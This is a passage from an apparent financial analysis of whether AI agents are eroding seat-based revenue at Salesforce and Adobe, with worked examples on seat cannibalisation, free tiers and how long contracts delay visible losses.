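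In December Salesforce also stopped publishing Agentforce's ARR, which it had reported for four quarters. Faisal notes that bundling makes the figure harder to isolate, and cites Semafor's observation that companies tend to drop a measure when it no longer helps their story. The earlier ARR of $1.5 billion is $375 million a quarter, or roughly 9 cents for each of the 4 billion tasks. If customers had paid the same for 7.2 billion tasks, ARR would have reached $2.7 billion, and Salesforce would probably have published it. More likely, many of the additional tasks came with licences or Slackbot and earned little extra. Still, Salesforce reported that AI bookings grew 180 per cent from a year earlier.

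The most important change, which attracted less attention, came in May 2026, when Salesforce (2026) reduced its main revenue categories to two, "Agentforce Apps" and "Data 360, Platform & Other". It had previously given separate figures for its sales and service programs. Lost help-desk seats would have shown up first in the service figures, which are now part of a larger category named after the AI product. Salesforce recalculated two earlier years on the new basis, so investors can at least compare growth rates.

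### New money or old seats

Suppose a customer has 1,000 seats at $150 each a month. It moves to a premium edition that includes AI agents and costs 70 per cent more per seat. The agents take over some of the work, so the customer gives up 300 seats.

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Before: 1,000 seats at $150 a month | $1,800,000 |
| After: 700 seats at $255 a month | $2,142,000 |
| Increase in the vendor's revenue | $342,000 |
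| Extra price of the premium edition, 700 seats at $105 a month | $882,000 |

If the vendor counts only the extra price as AI revenue, it reports $882,000, of which $540,000 replaces revenue from the seats it lost. If it counts the whole edition, it reports $2.1 million. Both figures are defensible, and the vendor is $342,000 better off either way. Its revenue would fall only if the customer gave up more than 41 per cent of its seats.

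The 70 per cent figure is realistic. *AI Cannibalization Is Hitting Salesforce and Adobe In Very Different Ways* (Sirois, 2026) reports that customers need premium editions costing 60 to 80 per cent more to use Claudeforce, which connects Anthropic's Claude to Salesforce data. By October only 5 per cent of the people using the sales and service programs had upgraded. Salesforce can therefore still sell the upgrade to most of them, but there is little evidence yet of how many seats customers will drop once they have paid for it.

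Half of Agentforce bookings in the July quarter came from customers buying more credits after using up their first ones. This is better evidence than a count of deals, because those customers had tried the product and paid again. The figure doesn't show whether they also cut seats, but on its August call Salesforce (2026) reported that seat numbers had grown and that losses of existing business were close to their lowest level.

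In the year to July 2026, Agentforce added about $1.1 billion of ARR, equal to 2.6 per cent of Salesforce's annual revenue a year earlier. Excluding acquisitions, Salesforce's revenue grew about 6 per cent, so the rest of the company grew by a little under 4 per cent. The same calculation for October 2025 gives about 8 per cent. This slowdown is consistent with agents taking revenue from seats, but also with Salesforce moving existing products into the Agentforce category, or with weak demand for ordinary reasons. Futurum Research's *Salesforce Q3 FY 2026* described marketing and commerce as soft spots in December 2025, and AI agents are not an obvious cause of weakness in either. The figures rule out only the most optimistic reading, in which AI revenue is added to an old business growing as fast as before.

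Customers' lack of readiness may also be holding Agentforce back. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* reported that many doubted their data was in good enough order for agents to use.

### Adobe: more revenue, fewer additions

Adobe looks stronger on revenue alone. Its revenue was $6.76 billion in the quarter to the end of August 2026, 13 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Adobe reports solid Q3, tops 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Some of that growth may also have come from an acquisition, since Adobe agreed in November 2025 to buy Semrush, a marketing software firm, for $1.9 billion. Its shares had nevertheless fallen 32 per cent in the year by 13 October.

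Adobe's main AI product is Firefly, a family of models that generate and edit images and video. Subscribers get a monthly allowance of credits and can pay for more. Adobe trained its own models largely on licensed pictures, which appeals to companies worried about copyright claims. Firefly also lets users choose models from Google and other suppliers.

In September 2025 Adobe (2025) reported more than $5 billion of "AI-influenced" ARR and more than $250 million of "AI-first" ARR. AI-influenced ARR covers established products that now contain AI features, so most of it comes from people who were already paying for Photoshop or Acrobat. AI-first ARR covers products built around AI, such as the Firefly app and Acrobat's AI Assistant. It had passed $650 million by August 2026, but that was only 2.4 per cent of Adobe's total ARR of $27.5 billion. Even if the whole increase was new money, it added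 less than 1.5 per cent to Adobe's revenue over the year.

Investors were more worried about net new ARR, the amount ARR grew during the period. An analyst on the September call calculated that it was down 36 to 37 per cent from a year earlier. Growth in Adobe's total contracted revenue (RPO, which includes contracts running beyond 12 months) also slowed, from 13 per cent in the quarter to February (Adobe, 2026) to 8 per cent by August.

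Revenue can keep growing well for some time after such a drop, so shareholders who wait to see the problem in revenue could be about a year late. Suppose a vendor with ARR of $25 billion has been adding $500 million a quarter, and additions then fall 36 per cent, to $320 million a quarter. Its year-on-year ARR growth slows from 8.7 per cent before the drop to 7.7 per cent in the next quarter, and takes a full year to fall to 5.1 per cent.

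By the formula used earlier, a 32 per cent fall in the share price is equivalent to investors cutting their forecast of long-run growth from 4 per cent a year to about 1.6 per cent. That is a gloomy view of a company growing 13 per cent, but an understandable one if they expected that rate to fall soon. Uncertainty also increased because Anil Chakravarthy was due to replace Shantanu Narayen as chief executive on 1 December.

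### Free users and cheaper rivals

Adobe's management says the company chose to grow more slowly. It held off raising prices and gave away more of its creative tools, and the number of people using the free versions passed 100 million. Steve Day, the interim finance chief, blamed this strategy for the slowdown in contracted revenue, since free users sign no contract.

By offering a free version, Adobe seems to be giving up some of its own paid sales before competitors take them, and it has good reasons to do so. Canva, which has long offered a free design program, made its professional Affinity software free as well in October 2025. People who once needed Photoshop to remove a background can now ask ChatGPT or Google's Gemini to do it. Someone who starts with Adobe's free version may pay Adobe later, but someone who learns on Canva probably won't.

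Adobe would need to convert many free users to raise its revenue much, though. If 1 per cent of the 100 million free users began paying $10 a month, Adobe would gain $120 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of its ARR. If 5 per cent did, it would gain 2.2 per cent. Each subscriber paying $50 a month who switches to the free version cancels out five new ones. Free users also cost Adobe money whenever they generate an image, unlike people who owned an old copy of Photoshop.

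The accounts can't show whether Adobe is offering free tools from a position of strength or because customers had already started leaving. Net new ARR would fall in both cases. Renewal rates among paying subscribers would distinguish them, but Adobe doesn't publish these in its quarterly results.

### Where each firm is exposed

Salesforce sells to organisations on long contracts. Adobe also has large corporate customers, but it sells to freelancers, students and occasional PDF users too, many of them on monthly or yearly plans. An individual can try a rival and cancel Adobe within days, but a professional studio's files and training still tie it to Adobe.

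| Route | Salesforce | Adobe |
|---|---|---|
| Customers need fewer seats | High: sales and support staff are its main users | Moderate: agencies may employ fewer designers |
| A general assistant does the task | Low for keeping records, higher for writing emails and reports | High for simple images and PDF work |
| Customers build the tool | Mostly extra features around the records | Occasional users have free substitutes, still too rough for most professionals |
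| Agents hide the interface | High: customers can work through Claude, ChatGPT or Copilot | Growing: Acrobat works inside ChatGPT and WhatsApp |

Two Salesforce customers that Sirois describes illustrate the first and last routes. The accounting software firm Xero gave all its customers an AI service agent, which resolved 62 per cent of queries without a human. Replit, which makes coding tools, builds its own screens on top of its Salesforce data. Both use Salesforce more heavily than before but now have less reason to pay for seats.

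Salesforce is trying to make a business of supplying data to other firms' AI. In December it announced ChatGPTforce, following similar links with Copilot and Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce after Dreamforce* (2026) considers how the company could grow in this role. Adobe has less to fall back on if customers stop using its software directly, because an AI assistant can make images itself but has to get customer records from somewhere.

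Sirois concluded in October that AI was hurting Adobe more than Salesforce. The reasoning about customer records is sound, and Adobe's slowing additions support it. Sirois also cited share prices, with Adobe down 32 per cent for the year and Salesforce only 11, but that evidence did not hold up. Within eight weeks Salesforce's shares were down about 30 per cent for the year.

### Which figures would move first

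Multi-year contracts can hide lost customers for a long time. Suppose a vendor has 300 customers, each paying $1 million a year on a three-year contract, and 100 contracts expire each year, spread evenly through the year. Then 30 per cent of the customers decide to leave as soon as their contracts allow, the rest stay, and nobody new signs up.

| Year after the decision | Renewals among contracts that expire | Contracted future revenue at year end | Revenue for the year |
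|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | −17% | −5% |
| 2 | 70% | −27% | −15% |
| 3 | 70% | −30% | −25% |
| 4 | 100% | −30% | −30% |

The last two columns compare each year with the level before the decision. The renewal rate shows the full damage as soon as contracts start to expire. Contracted revenue shows more than half of the damage within a year. By then revenue has dropped by only 5 per cent, which an optimistic manager could attribute to a weak economy.

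How a company defines its renewal rate matters as much as the rate itself. The vendor in the example loses 30 of its 300 customers in the first year, so it could truthfully report that it kept 90 per cent of its business. Salesforce's attrition rate of about 8 per cent is a share of all its contract value, including contracts that customers could not yet leave. If about half of that value comes up for renewal each year, Salesforce is losing roughly 16 per cent of the value up for renewal. Longer contracts would lower the published attrition rate without making customers more loyal, and Benioff told analysts in December that Salesforce had extended contracts "across all segments".

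The published figures that give the earliest warning are these:

| Figure | Salesforce | Adobe |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals | Loses about 8% of contract value a year | Not in its quarterly results |
| Paid seats | "Durable", according to Benioff, but no number | More than 100 million free creative users, but no count of paying ones |
| Net new business | Fastest growth in four years (July quarter) | Net new ARR down 36–37% (August quarter) |
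| Contracted revenue, next 12 months | Up 14%, with 9% forecast for January | |
| All contracted revenue | Up 10% | Up 8% |

At the end of October, Salesforce had $65.3 billion of contracted revenue still to be recognised (RPO). Of this, $33.6 billion was due within 12 months and $31.7 billion in later years. The later portion was only 5 per cent larger than a year before, even though the total now includes Informatica. If customers were signing longer contracts, that portion should have grown fastest. Timing may explain some of the slow growth, because contracts run down until customers renew, and Salesforce signs much of its business in the quarter to January. The next results, which cover that quarter, should show whether it does.

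Seat numbers would be more useful than any of these, particularly if they covered the sales and service programs separately, as would the share of seats in use. A company that has moved half of its support queries to an AI agent may keep paying for idle seats until its contract ends, but the vendor can see from its own records that nobody is logging in to them.

Adobe's next results, due on 9 December according to MarketWatch, will cover September to November, including October, when the Craft suite came out. Few subscribers are likely to have left for such unfinished programs, so a good quarter would be weak evidence that Adobe is safe from the third route. Another steep fall in net new ARR would be harder for Adobe to explain, because it would mean that either free users are still not paying or paying ones are leaving.
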